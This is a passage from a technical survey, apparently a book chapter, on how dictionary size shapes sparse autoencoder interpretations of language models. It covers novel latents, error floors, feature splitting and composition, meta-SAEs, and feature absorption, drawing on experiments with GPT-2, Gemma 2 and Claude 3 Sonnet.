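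The latent for "make sure" is one of the 657. Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where this latent does not fire, the squared error is 2.70 for the smaller dictionary and 2.23 for the larger one, a gap of 0.48. Where it fires, the errors are 3.29 and 2.52, and the gap grows to 0.77. Because both dictionaries have higher error on this text, the wider gap is better evidence that the smaller dictionary lacks the concept than its high error alone. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 latents.

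### How the count of novel latents depends on the threshold

Raising the similarity threshold can only increase the number of novel latents, and the same threshold doesn't work for every model. Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, because latents above that similarity tended to make the error worse.

A similarity of 0.4 is far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activations overlap by about 0.02. But a single latent with a similarity of 0.4 to the larger SAE's latent can supply only 16% of its squared strength, so by the simple calculation above, the larger SAE's latent should still help. It doesn't, probably because several latents in the smaller dictionary each overlap with it. Three latents at right angles to one another, each with a similarity of 0.41 to the larger SAE's latent,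 can together supply half of its squared strength.

The same effect can inflate the count for GPT-2. Suppose a latent in the larger dictionary represents an equal mix of three orthogonal concepts, and the smaller dictionary has a separate latent for each. The mixed latent's cosine similarity to each of the three is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, so the cosine rule counts it as novel even though the smaller dictionary can reconstruct it perfectly. Measuring the change in error would reveal this mistake.

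Some latents look novel even when the dictionary hasn't grown. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size, 6% of latents had no match with a similarity above 0.7, well below the 43% for the doubled dictionary. But this baseline is much higher under a stricter definition of a match. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, paired latents one to one and required a similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. It found that two SAEs of equal size shared only 53% of their latents, which leaves 47% unmatched.

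There is good evidence that novel latents exist, because adding them to the smaller dictionary reduces its error. How many there are depends a lot on the rule used to match latents.

### Scores for eight dictionary sizes

The GPT-2 experiments also provide an unusually clean record of what size does to reconstruction scores. Leask and colleagues trained all eight dictionaries on the same layer, with the same 300 million tokens and the same sparsity penalty, and doubled the number of latents each time:

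| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Change from doubling | Loss recovered (zero ablation) | Gain in points | Loss recovered (mean ablation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – | 91.5% | – | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | −18% | 94.2% | 2.7 | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | −15% | 95.5% | 1.3 | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | −14% | 96.5% | 1.0 | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | −10% | 97.1% | 0.6 | 95.8% |
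| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | −9% | 97.5% | 0.4 | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | −9% | 97.8% | 0.3 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | −6% | 98.0% | 0.2 | 97.0% |

Each doubling of dictionary size reduces squared error, but by less and less. The first two doublings added 2,304 latents and account for just over half of the total reduction, while the last added 49,152 latents and accounts for 4%.

The number of latents the SAE uses per token (L0) rises from 35.2 to 43.8 over the first three doublings of dictionary size. This should improve reconstruction regardless of size, so it should account for some of the early gains. From 6,144 latents upwards, L0 stays between 42.4 and 43.9 but reconstruction error still falls by 30%, so size also has an effect of its own.

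Every row uses the same network and layer. The only deliberate difference between the SAE that recovers 91.5% of the loss and the one that recovers 98.0% is the number of latents, so the higher score doesn't mean that the network is easier to explain. Dictionary size also affects comparisons between networks. The Gemma Scope dictionary with 16,384 latents recovers 98.3% under zero ablation. Comparing it with GPT-2's largest dictionary suggests that the two layers are about equally well explained, but its unrecovered loss is at least a third smaller than that of the GPT-2 dictionaries with 12,288 and 24,576 latents, which are closer to it in size. A single reconstruction score therefore reflects the size of the dictionary as much as the network, and comparisons need scores at several sizes with L0 held roughly constant.

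Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a better latent for any particular concept. Leask and colleagues tested how well the best single latent in each GPT-2 dictionary could predict properties of text, such as language or the sentiment of an Amazon review. Across eight datasets, accuracy didn't rise steadily with dictionary size, and the pattern varied by dataset.

### Which concepts have a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet

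Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, looked for specific missing concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time. They trained dictionaries of 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the model's middle layer. All three explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. Many latents in the larger two were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The three dictionaries had roughly 1 million, 2.7 million and 12 million live latents.

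Templeton and colleagues checked for a concept by giving the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and taking the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote a description of what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any description specifically picked out the concept. The description "Mid-20th-century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but it would barely pass if "especially" replaced "such as".

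Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. Yet Templeton and colleagues searched their largest dictionary and found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. Their test can miss latents because the judge sees only the five strongest, but they still took the result as a sign that the model has many more features than they had found.

The reconstruction may still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. If a dictionary has latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", together they specify New York City. So we can't conclude that the reconstruction loses the 40% of boroughs that lack their own latents, although a researcher looking for a latent that detects one of them won't find it.

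Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, and rare elements didn't. Templeton and colleagues then measured how the presence of a latent depended on a concept's frequency for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose names with few other meanings and counted how often each name appeared as a separate word, though this still causes some errors, for example with "lead". The larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency at which a latent became likely was similar in all four categories.

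In each dictionary, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. When Templeton and colleagues rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincided.

Learning rare concepts therefore takes a great deal of computation. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents, more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn each concept, the training data must grow in proportion too. Training computation scales with the number of latents times the amount of data, so reaching concepts ten times rarer would take about a hundred times the computation.

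Claude 3 Sonnet and the SAEs were trained on very similar mixtures of text, so Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether a rare concept lacks a latent because it was rare in the model's training data or in the SAE's. The count of live latents in the largest dictionary is also approximate. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million, in which case it would be counted as dead.

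### Why common concepts come first

A simple model reproduces this order. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as a choice about how to divide $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ appears on a share $p_i$ of the data. Each time it appears, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. A latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the average loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so the loss is lowest when each of the $N$ most common features has one latent.

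If the frequencies of features, ranked from most to least common, follow a power law with $p_i$ proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, then summing over the features still missing gives a reducible error proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, each doubling of the dictionary would remove about 29% of that error. Each added latent captures a new feature, but that feature is rarer than the previous one, so the score improves less.

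In this model, each feature needs only one latent. But a feature manifold, such as the circle that days of the week may form, can use many more, with each latent covering a shorter arc. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss levelled off only after dozens of latents. If the error on a manifold with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$, there is a tradeoff in training between refining common manifolds and finding rare features.

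The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. At the best allocation, one more latent saves the same amount wherever it goes, so $p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$ is the same for every feature that has latents. Suppose all the features are manifolds of this kind. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the common ones take so many latents that the number of features found, $D$, grows more slowly than the dictionary:

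$$D \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation by Michaud and colleagues where only the most common feature was a manifold, 100 million latents found just 3 million features. Reconstruction error keeps falling in this situation, so the completeness score would keep improving even though most of the new latents added no new concept.

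Whether this happens in real SAEs is unknown, because Michaud and colleagues don't know the true feature frequencies or the shapes of the manifolds. One of their own experiments was encouraging: when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing up the manifold early. The results for Claude 3 Sonnet don't answer the question either. In the model, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the good case and $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the bad one. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both small, both predictions are close to the observed $1/N$.

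### Error that larger dictionaries don't remove

If missing concepts were the only source of error, a big enough dictionary would eliminate it. But when OpenAI researchers led by Leo Gao studied how the error falls with size, the curve that fitted best had a constant at the end, as Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recount in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. At a fixed L0 it has the form:

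$$\text{error}(N) = A\,N^{-\alpha} + B$$

$B$ is the error that would remain however many latents one added. A curve of this form with $\alpha = 0.45$ and $B = 0.94$ fits the errors of the eight GPT-2 dictionaries to within about 0.02. That value of $B$ would be over 80% of the largest dictionary's error. The estimate is rough because L0 varied and all eight dictionaries had the same amount of training data, which may have been too little for the largest ones.

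Engels and colleagues looked for what might make up the floor. Suppose an SAE lacks a latent for one feature, and that feature's direction is at right angles to all the others. The resulting error is just the part of the activation that lies along the missing direction, which is a linear function of the activation. They therefore trained a linear map $\mathbf{T}$ to predict the error from the activation and called whatever was left the nonlinear error, $\mathbf{r}$:

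$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{T}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{r}$$

Missing features should show up mainly in $\mathbf{T}\mathbf{x}$. Across many SAEs, the linear map explained 15% to 72% of the variation in the error. It explained less for wider dictionaries, as expected if they miss fewer features. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear error stayed at about the same share of the activations' variance as the dictionary grew, provided L0 stayed the same. At four other layers it fell somewhat with dictionary size, though there were fewer dictionaries to compare.

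Further tests suggest that the nonlinear error isn't just a collection of undiscovered concepts. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each kind of error. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on a test of their labels, though both differences are modest. A better method of choosing latent strengths, with the dictionary unchanged, reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but barely reduced the nonlinear part, so a weak encoder probably isn't the main cause of the nonlinear error.

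When Engels and colleagues added the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the language model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the error's size. They also found that larger dictionaries mostly do badly on the same tokens as smaller ones. Multiplying a smaller dictionary's error on each token by a constant gives a good prediction of a larger dictionary's error on that token.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometric Wall* that some of the error floor comes from curvature. While the same few latents are active, an SAE adds up their directions and can only produce points on a flat surface. If activations lie on a curved surface, each flat patch touches it at one point, and the error grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance from that point.

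Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 Gemma Scope SAEs across all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had SAEs of only two dictionary sizes, which is too few to estimate a floor, but six layers had enough sizes. Within each model, the activations had more curvature and varied in more independent directions in layers with higher estimated floors. Six layers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

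They therefore also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces, where they could vary curvature and dimension separately. The SAEs rebuilt the flat surfaces almost perfectly. Among surfaces with at least seven dimensions, curvature alone explained 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest dictionary size, and dimension alone explained 23%. But dimension explained 82% of the variation in how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature explained 9%.

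The error may still be able to reach zero. The largest Gemma Scope dictionaries had less training relative to their size, which could make an error floor look higher than it is, and Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the floor would persist with unlimited latents. On any fixed set of activations, a large enough dictionary can remove the error completely. It can have one latent for each activation, pointing in that activation's direction, with the SAE keeping only the highest-scoring latent for each input. Each activation's own latent then scores highest, so the SAE reconstructs the activation exactly. This dictionary would explain 100% of the variance and recover 100% of the loss with an L0 of 1, but its latents would be a list of memorised activations.

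## Splitting and combining of concepts as dictionaries grow

In the GPT-2 comparison, 57% of the latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary had a close match in the 768-latent dictionary, so they mostly represent information that the smaller dictionary already captured. Dividing the same information among latents differently barely affects how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, but it can completely change which concepts have their own latent.

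### Detecting a split

The best-known example of feature splitting, from 2023, involves base64 text. Base64 is a way of writing any data, such as an email attachment, with only letters, digits and a few symbols. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 text in a small dictionary and three in a larger one. Of the three, one fires on letters in base64, one on digits in base64, and one on base64 that encodes ASCII text.

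Chanin and colleagues found that the concept "starts with L" was split across latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents. One latent fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". To find such cases automatically, they used k-sparse probes, linear classifiers that read only $k$ latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, then kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone.

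They count a concept as split if going from $k$ to $k+1$ latents raises the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. For "L", the score jumped when the probe could use a second latent, while for "N" it stayed roughly level. They chose 0.03 after looking at clear cases, where the score rose by 0.05 to 0.1. Splits were more common in dictionaries with a lower L0.

Suppose the pieces of a split concept never overlap and never fire wrongly. A probe that catches a share $r$ of the true cases then has an F1 of $2r/(1+r)$, so a jump from 0.9 to 1 means that the second latent added the last 18% of cases. If a concept splits into $n$ equal pieces, the second piece raises F1 by

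$$\frac{2n}{(n+1)(n+2)}$$

This is 0.33 for two pieces but below 0.03 for 64, so the test can miss the most extreme splits. The test also uses only one dictionary, so it can't show that a smaller dictionary had a single latent for the same concept.

Chanin and colleagues don't consider this kind of splitting a serious problem, because both "L" latents are easy to find and some uses may call for the finer distinction. But a completeness score depends on whether the researcher credits one latent or both together.

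### Colours and shapes

A larger dictionary can also merge concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). A small dictionary might have six latents, one for each attribute. A larger one might have nine, one for each coloured shape, such as "blue square".

Suppose that the nine objects are equally common and that every attribute has strength 1 and its own direction, at right angles to the others. Both dictionaries then reconstruct every activation exactly, but the attribute dictionary uses two active latents for each object and the object dictionary uses one. The object dictionary also has a lower penalty if the penalty is on the sum of the latents' strengths. The two attribute latents each fire at 1, for a total of 2, while "blue square" points halfway between "blue" and "square" and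 fires at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the nine object latents once the dictionary is large enough to hold them, even though colour and shape are independent.

A completeness test might require each concept on a reference list to have one latent with an F1 of at least 0.8. In the object dictionary, the best latent for "blue" is the latent for any of the three blue objects. It fires only on blue objects but catches just a third of them, so its F1 is 0.5. In the attribute dictionary, the best latent for "blue square" is "blue" or "square". Either one catches every blue square, but only a third of its firings are correct, so its F1 is also 0.5.

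| | Six attribute latents | Nine object latents |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 100% | 100% |
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
| Attributes covered by one latent | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Objects covered by one latent | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Average F1 over all 15 concepts | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Attributes covered by several latents | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Objects covered by several latents | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

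The same dictionary can score 0% or 100% depending on whether the list contains attributes or objects. If the list contains all 15 concepts, the scores depend on how many of each kind there are, so they don't show which dictionary is more complete. The object dictionary has the higher average because nine of the 15 concepts are objects.

The last two rows show that both dictionaries are complete for both lists when a concept can be read from several latents. In the object dictionary, an object is blue if any of the three blue latents fires. In the attribute dictionary, a probe can detect a blue square by adding the activations of "blue" and "square" and checking whether the total is above 1.5. The total is 2 for a blue square and at most 1 for any other object.

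Coverage depends on the rule for combining latents. The rule for board reconstruction uses only latents with a precision of at least 0.95. Under this rule, the object dictionary would still cover every attribute, but the attribute dictionary would cover no objects, since "blue" has a precision of only a third for "blue square".

Reading concepts from many latents also lets a dictionary pass the test more easily without isolating those concepts. If a dictionary has one latent for each combination of 30 colours and 30 shapes, a researcher would have to find 30 of its 900 latents to detect "blue". A probe on the raw activations could detect it without a dictionary. If the number of latents is unlimited, the test mainly shows that the reconstruction preserved the information.

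Splitting is also hard to distinguish from composition in this example. Someone who started with either the "blue" latent or the "square" latent would say that it had split into three. If the network represents "digit" separately from "base64", the latent for digits in base64 is a composition too. Leask and colleagues found signs of composition when they stitched GPT-2 dictionaries together, since some latents in the larger dictionary closely resembled several in the smaller one.

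### Breaking latents into parts

If the latents in a large dictionary are combinations, they should be separable into parts. Leask and colleagues tried to separate them with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a network's activations. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to rebuild each direction.

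The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

The meta-latents explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. To test the labels, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent's own label from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, while random guessing would get 20%.

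The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of a similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They concluded that latents in large dictionaries are often combinations of latents from smaller ones, and therefore not atomic.

The latents overlap more than chance would produce. If all the directions were random, the best four of the 2,304 meta-latents would explain only about 5% of a latent's direction in GPT-2's 768-dimensional space. But the overlap doesn't show that "Einstein" is made of the listed parts, because 45% of the variance remains unexplained. With about 21 latents for each meta-latent, the meta-SAE has too few meta-latents to use one for something that only one latent has. Anything unique to "Einstein" would therefore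 be in the unexplained part.

The meta-SAE could produce the same breakdown if the network had an indivisible direction for Einstein that lay close to its directions for scientists and Germans because these concepts appear in similar texts. "Californian cities" looks like an association of this kind, since cities aren't part of the concept of an operating system. The matching test can't separate the two explanations either. Its four wrong answers were random latents, so "science", "famous people" and "German" would be enough to distinguish Einstein from rugby, but perhaps not from Max Planck.

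Researchers also choose the meta-SAE's size. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could give every latent its own entry and explain 100% of the variance with one active meta-latent per latent, so every latent would look atomic. With fewer meta-latents, more latents look composite. A second, smaller meta-SAE could break down the meta-latents themselves. The experiment supports the claim that larger dictionaries reuse much of what smaller ones contain, but it doesn't show which dictionary, if any, contains the basic units. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether such units exist.

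### Why hierarchies split

Base64 and its digits form a hierarchy because digits in base64 appear only where there is base64. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows that the usual training objective rules out a large dictionary that keeps the general latent and adds specific ones beside it.

Dorrell analyses an idealised dictionary with no encoder, where each activation gets the best possible latent strengths. The loss is the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths. Strengths can't be negative and every direction has length 1.

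If the features "dog" and "labrador" have directions at right angles, and a text about a labrador contains both at strength 1, two separate latents have a total strength of 2. If the labrador latent is tilted slightly towards "dog", so that it supplies a tenth of the dog direction, its strength rises to only 1.005, while the dog latent's strength can drop to 0.9. The total falls to 1.905 and the reconstruction is still exact. Tilting the labrador latent further keeps reducing the total, until it supplies the whole dog direction at strength 1.41 and the dog latent no longer activates on labradors.

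This works because every labrador is a dog. If the labrador feature sometimes appeared without the dog feature, the tilted latent would add some of the dog direction where it didn't belong. The dog latent couldn't cancel it, because latent activations can't be negative.

Dorrell turns this reasoning into a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy. For two latents $a$ and $b$, let $\theta$ be the angle between their directions, and compare the activation of $b$ with its average:

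$$r_b = \frac{f_b}{\bar f_b} - 1$$

If $b$ is off, $r_b$ is −1. For the pair, $-\cos\theta$ must lie between the lowest and highest values that $r_b$ takes while $a$ is off. The full condition applies to all the latents at once.

Suppose $b$ fires on 10% of inputs at a constant strength, independently of $a$. While $a$ is off, $r_b$ is either −1 or 9, so every angle is allowed. But if $a$ is "dog" and $b$ is "labrador", $b$ is always off when $a$ is off, so $r_b$ is always −1 there. Then $\cos\theta$ must be 1, so the two latents must have the same direction. A latent that fires only while another is firing therefore can't be part of an optimal dictionary.

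The dictionary can satisfy the condition by giving each breed its own latent and dropping "dog", which is feature splitting. It can also keep a "dog" latent that doesn't fire when a breed latent does, which is feature absorption. Dorrell shows that a dictionary too small for a labrador latent can't be optimal if it leaves the labrador direction entirely in the error, so an optimal one has to mix some of that direction into "dog". The broad latent in a small dictionary may therefore already blend the concepts it later splits into.

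Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. On the kind of text used for training, none of the about 14 million ordered pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents broke the condition. No pair broke it on English Wikipedia either, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loan words rarely fired on the training text but fired widely on French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent fired.

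If a dictionary has no general latent alongside its specific ones, we can't infer that the network lacks the general concept, because the training objective would remove such pairs whether or not the network represents the hierarchy.

### Whether splitting stops

If two latents fire on an activation with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, a single latent pointing straight at the result can replace them at a lower cost, because the sum of two sides of a triangle exceeds the third:

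$$s_1 + s_2 \;\geq\; \|s_1\mathbf{d}_1 + s_2\mathbf{d}_2\|$$

The two sides are equal only if the directions are the same. With enough latents, the ideal dictionary therefore uses one latent for each activation, except that activations on the same ray (a straight line outwards from the decoder's constant offset) can share a latent without increasing the training loss. Dorrell concludes that splitting continues until every ray of data has its own latent. The memorised list of activations described earlier is therefore an optimum of the training objective as well as a way to score 100%.

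Splitting ends if the data has few rays. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, and only four latents were active, one for each arm. The coloured shapes have nine rays, so in the limit of a weak penalty their dictionary would use only nine latents, however large it was. A feature that varies only in strength gets one latent if it is absent more than half the time, and two latents with opposite directions if it is present more than half the time.

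Real activations rarely lie on exactly the same ray, so the theory suggests a limit of one latent per training token. Dictionaries in use are far smaller. The largest GPT-2 dictionary had 98,304 latents and 300 million training tokens, or about one latent per 3,000 tokens. At such sizes, the theory doesn't predict whether an extra latent will split an old concept or find a new one. It also leaves out the encoder, which may be unable to pick out each ray, and the theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

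An experiment from December 2025 found that splitting can stop early. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compare the question to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets finer. They trained a network with 64 hidden neurons on three tasks, each of which asks whether a set of four bits contains an odd or even number of ones. They then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents on the network and counted "effective features":

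$$F = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation. If 100 latents are equally active, $F$ is 100. The count levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty coefficient was 0.1 or more, but kept growing at every size tested when the coefficient was 0.01. A coefficient of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

Bereska and colleagues interpret the plateau as a sign that they were measuring the network's own structure, and they attribute the growth under the weak penalty to splitting. The count, $F$, rises much more when latents split evenly than when the dictionary gains rare latents. If each of 100 equal latents split into two equal halves, $F$ would double to 200. If the dictionary instead gained 100 rare latents that together had 1% of the activation, $F$ would rise only to about 106. The plateau is therefore good evidence against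 widespread, even splitting, but the dictionary could still have gained many rare latents.

Dorrell's theory also predicts less splitting under a stronger penalty. Take two activations of length 1 separated by a small angle $\theta$ (in radians), and let the constant offset be zero. Giving each its own latent, instead of one shared latent halfway between them, lowers Dorrell's loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\theta^2(1-\lambda)$$

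per activation. The benefit shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and disappears at $\lambda = 1$, where the activations are no longer worth a latent at all. Below that point it is small but positive, so an ideal dictionary would still split. A trained SAE may miss such small gains. Bereska and colleagues also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which makes it harder for neighbouring latents to fire separately.

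These results don't conflict, but the plateau is weak evidence about language models because the tasks have a limited number of distinct inputs and the largest dictionary had only 1,024 latents. Bereska and colleagues found that very large dictionaries made their count less accurate even in toy models with known features, and they recommend comparing counts only between SAEs with the same settings. It is also hard to tell what penalty is adequate for a language model if the main sign of an adequate one is that the count levels off. According to a separate 2026 theory, discussed in a later section, broad latents return in very large dictionaries.

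### Features that form curves

Splitting has no natural end for a feature that varies continuously in direction, such as position on a circle. In the circle experiment by Michaud and colleagues, increasing the number of arcs from 4 to 8 and then 24 reduced the loss only slightly.

The gain is slight because four latents at right angles around the circle can already rebuild every point exactly, using at most two at a time. Adding more can only reduce the total activation strength, which can't go below the radius. This total averages 1.27 times the radius with four latents, 1.05 times with eight evenly spaced latents, and 1.006 times with 24.

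Suppose a reference list contains the concept "some position on this circle", such as "a day of the week". In the dictionary with four latents, each latent fires on half the circle and has an F1 of 0.67 for the concept. The best F1 for a single latent falls to 0.40 with eight latents and 0.15 with 24. The general concept therefore seems to disappear as the dictionary grows, even though reconstruction is perfect in all three dictionaries. Together, the latents still detect the concept perfectly, because at least one of them fires at every point.

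*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found similar patterns in curves and surfaces of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. Each latent responded to a limited region, its response changed smoothly along the curve, and neighbouring latents overlapped. The shape could be recovered from the latents' joint activity but not from any single latent. TopK SAEs tended to divide the space by angle, while SAEs with an L1 penalty tended to divide it with straight boundaries.

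For such features, there is no clear way to count the concepts a dictionary has found. It would be wrong to count the 24 arcs as 24 separate concepts, or as 24 failures to capture a single concept.

### Scores that test latents one at a time

Splitting can also lower scores that measure whether each latent does something recognisable on its own. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, test latents using only the model's weights. One test concerns attention heads, which compute a query and a key for each token. A token takes the most information from tokens whose keys match its query.

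Liu and Deng treat one latent as a query and every latent in the dictionary as a possible key. They score each match and convert the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. A latent counts as a "query specialist" if, in at least one head of the next layer, its ten highest-scoring keys receive more than 95% of the attention. When Liu and Deng removed query specialists, attention changed at least 43 times as much, in the median pair, as when they removed comparable latents that did not qualify.

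On average across layers, 53.8% of latents passed for Gemma 2 9B, with dictionaries of 16,384 latents. For Llama-3.1-8B, with dictionaries of 32,768, only 9.8% passed. Liu and Deng suggest splitting as one possible reason. Suppose one latent with direction $\mathbf{x}$ plays a certain role in attention, and a larger dictionary replaces it with two latents that share the direction:

$$\mathbf{x} = \alpha\mathbf{x} + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{x}$$

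The first piece then gets only a fraction $\alpha$ of the original score for every key. Because attention shares depend exponentially on scores, a modest drop in scores can make a latent fail. If the ten best keys score 12 and the other 16,374 score 0, the ten receive 99% of the attention. If their scores are halved to 6, they receive 20%.

This derivation has a gap because Liu and Deng leave out normalisation for simplicity, but their test first rescales each latent's direction to a standard length. Two pieces that point the same way would therefore each get the same score as the original latent. The argument works better for pieces that point in different directions. If "blue" has the role and "square" contributes nothing to it, the latent for "blue square" gets 0.71 times the score of "blue". The ten keys that scored 12 now score about 8.5 and receive 75% of the attention, so the latent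 fails even though the dictionary still contains everything needed for the role.

The comparison between Gemma and Llama can't show how much splitting contributes, mainly because the models and their SAEs differ. A larger dictionary would have a lower pass rate even if the number of specialists stayed the same, but here the number is also lower, at about 3,200 latents in Llama (9.8% of 32,768) compared with about 8,800 in Gemma (53.8% of 16,384). Each latent in the Llama dictionary also competes against twice as many keys. A fair test would use dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer.

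Leask and colleagues did something closer to this with their eight GPT-2 dictionaries. For each of several classes of text, they chose and removed up to 50 latents, then measured how well this disrupted a probe for that class without disturbing the probes for other classes. On two datasets, the score tended to fall as the dictionaries grew, though not at every step. If a concept is spread over hundreds of latents, removing 50 leaves most of it in place, which could explain the decline. Some of the 50 may also be compositions that include other classes, so removing them could disturb the other probes. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish between these two causes.

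## Absorption of general concepts into specific ones

Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting. When a general latent splits, it disappears from the dictionary, so a researcher who looks for it will find it missing. In absorption, the general latent stays in the dictionary with a label that looks right, but it doesn't activate on some of the cases the label covers.

Chanin and colleagues found this while testing whether latents can tell which letter a word starts with. First letters suit this test because every word's first letter is known and the model can usually name it. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and took the activation at the new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and kept the rest for testing. For each probe, they then picked the latent with the most similar encoder row.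 None of the Gemma Scope dictionaries they tested, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, had first-letter latents that matched the probes' average F1. The activations therefore contain information about first letters that these latents miss.

### The latent that is silent on "short"

In one of the smaller dictionaries, for layer 3, the "starts with S" latent (latent 6510) does not fire on "short". Latent 1085, which detects "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word, fires instead.

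Latent 1085's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires, presumably on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 normally would.

Chanin and colleagues ran two ablation experiments to test whether the model uses this part of latent 1085. In the first, they set one latent at a time to zero and kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so that nothing else changed. They measured the model's logit for S (the score before conversion to a probability) minus the average logit of the other 25 letters. Removing latent 1085 changed this difference by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by well under 0.5. A drop of 6 makes S about 400 times less likely relative to a typical other letter.

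Latent 1085 probably also carries information about what "short" means, which could have caused this effect. In the second experiment, they therefore removed the S direction from the latent before setting the latent to zero, and the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The S component makes up less than 2% of the squared length of the latent's direction but accounts for nearly all of the latent's influence on this task.

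Absorption could also explain why Chanin and colleagues had mixed results when they tried to change the letter the model gave for a word. They set the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for another letter to its usual strength. Some words switched completely to the new letter and others were unaffected. Setting latent 6510 to zero can't remove the S direction from "short", because latent 6510 is already zero there and latent 1085 still supplies that direction. The edits worked better with the smaller dictionaries, which had less absorption.

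### Why training favours absorption

Dorrell's labrador example showed why an ideal dictionary would move the general direction into a specific latent, but it left out the encoder, which has to turn the general latent off when the specific latent is active. Chanin and colleagues give a proof that includes the encoder.

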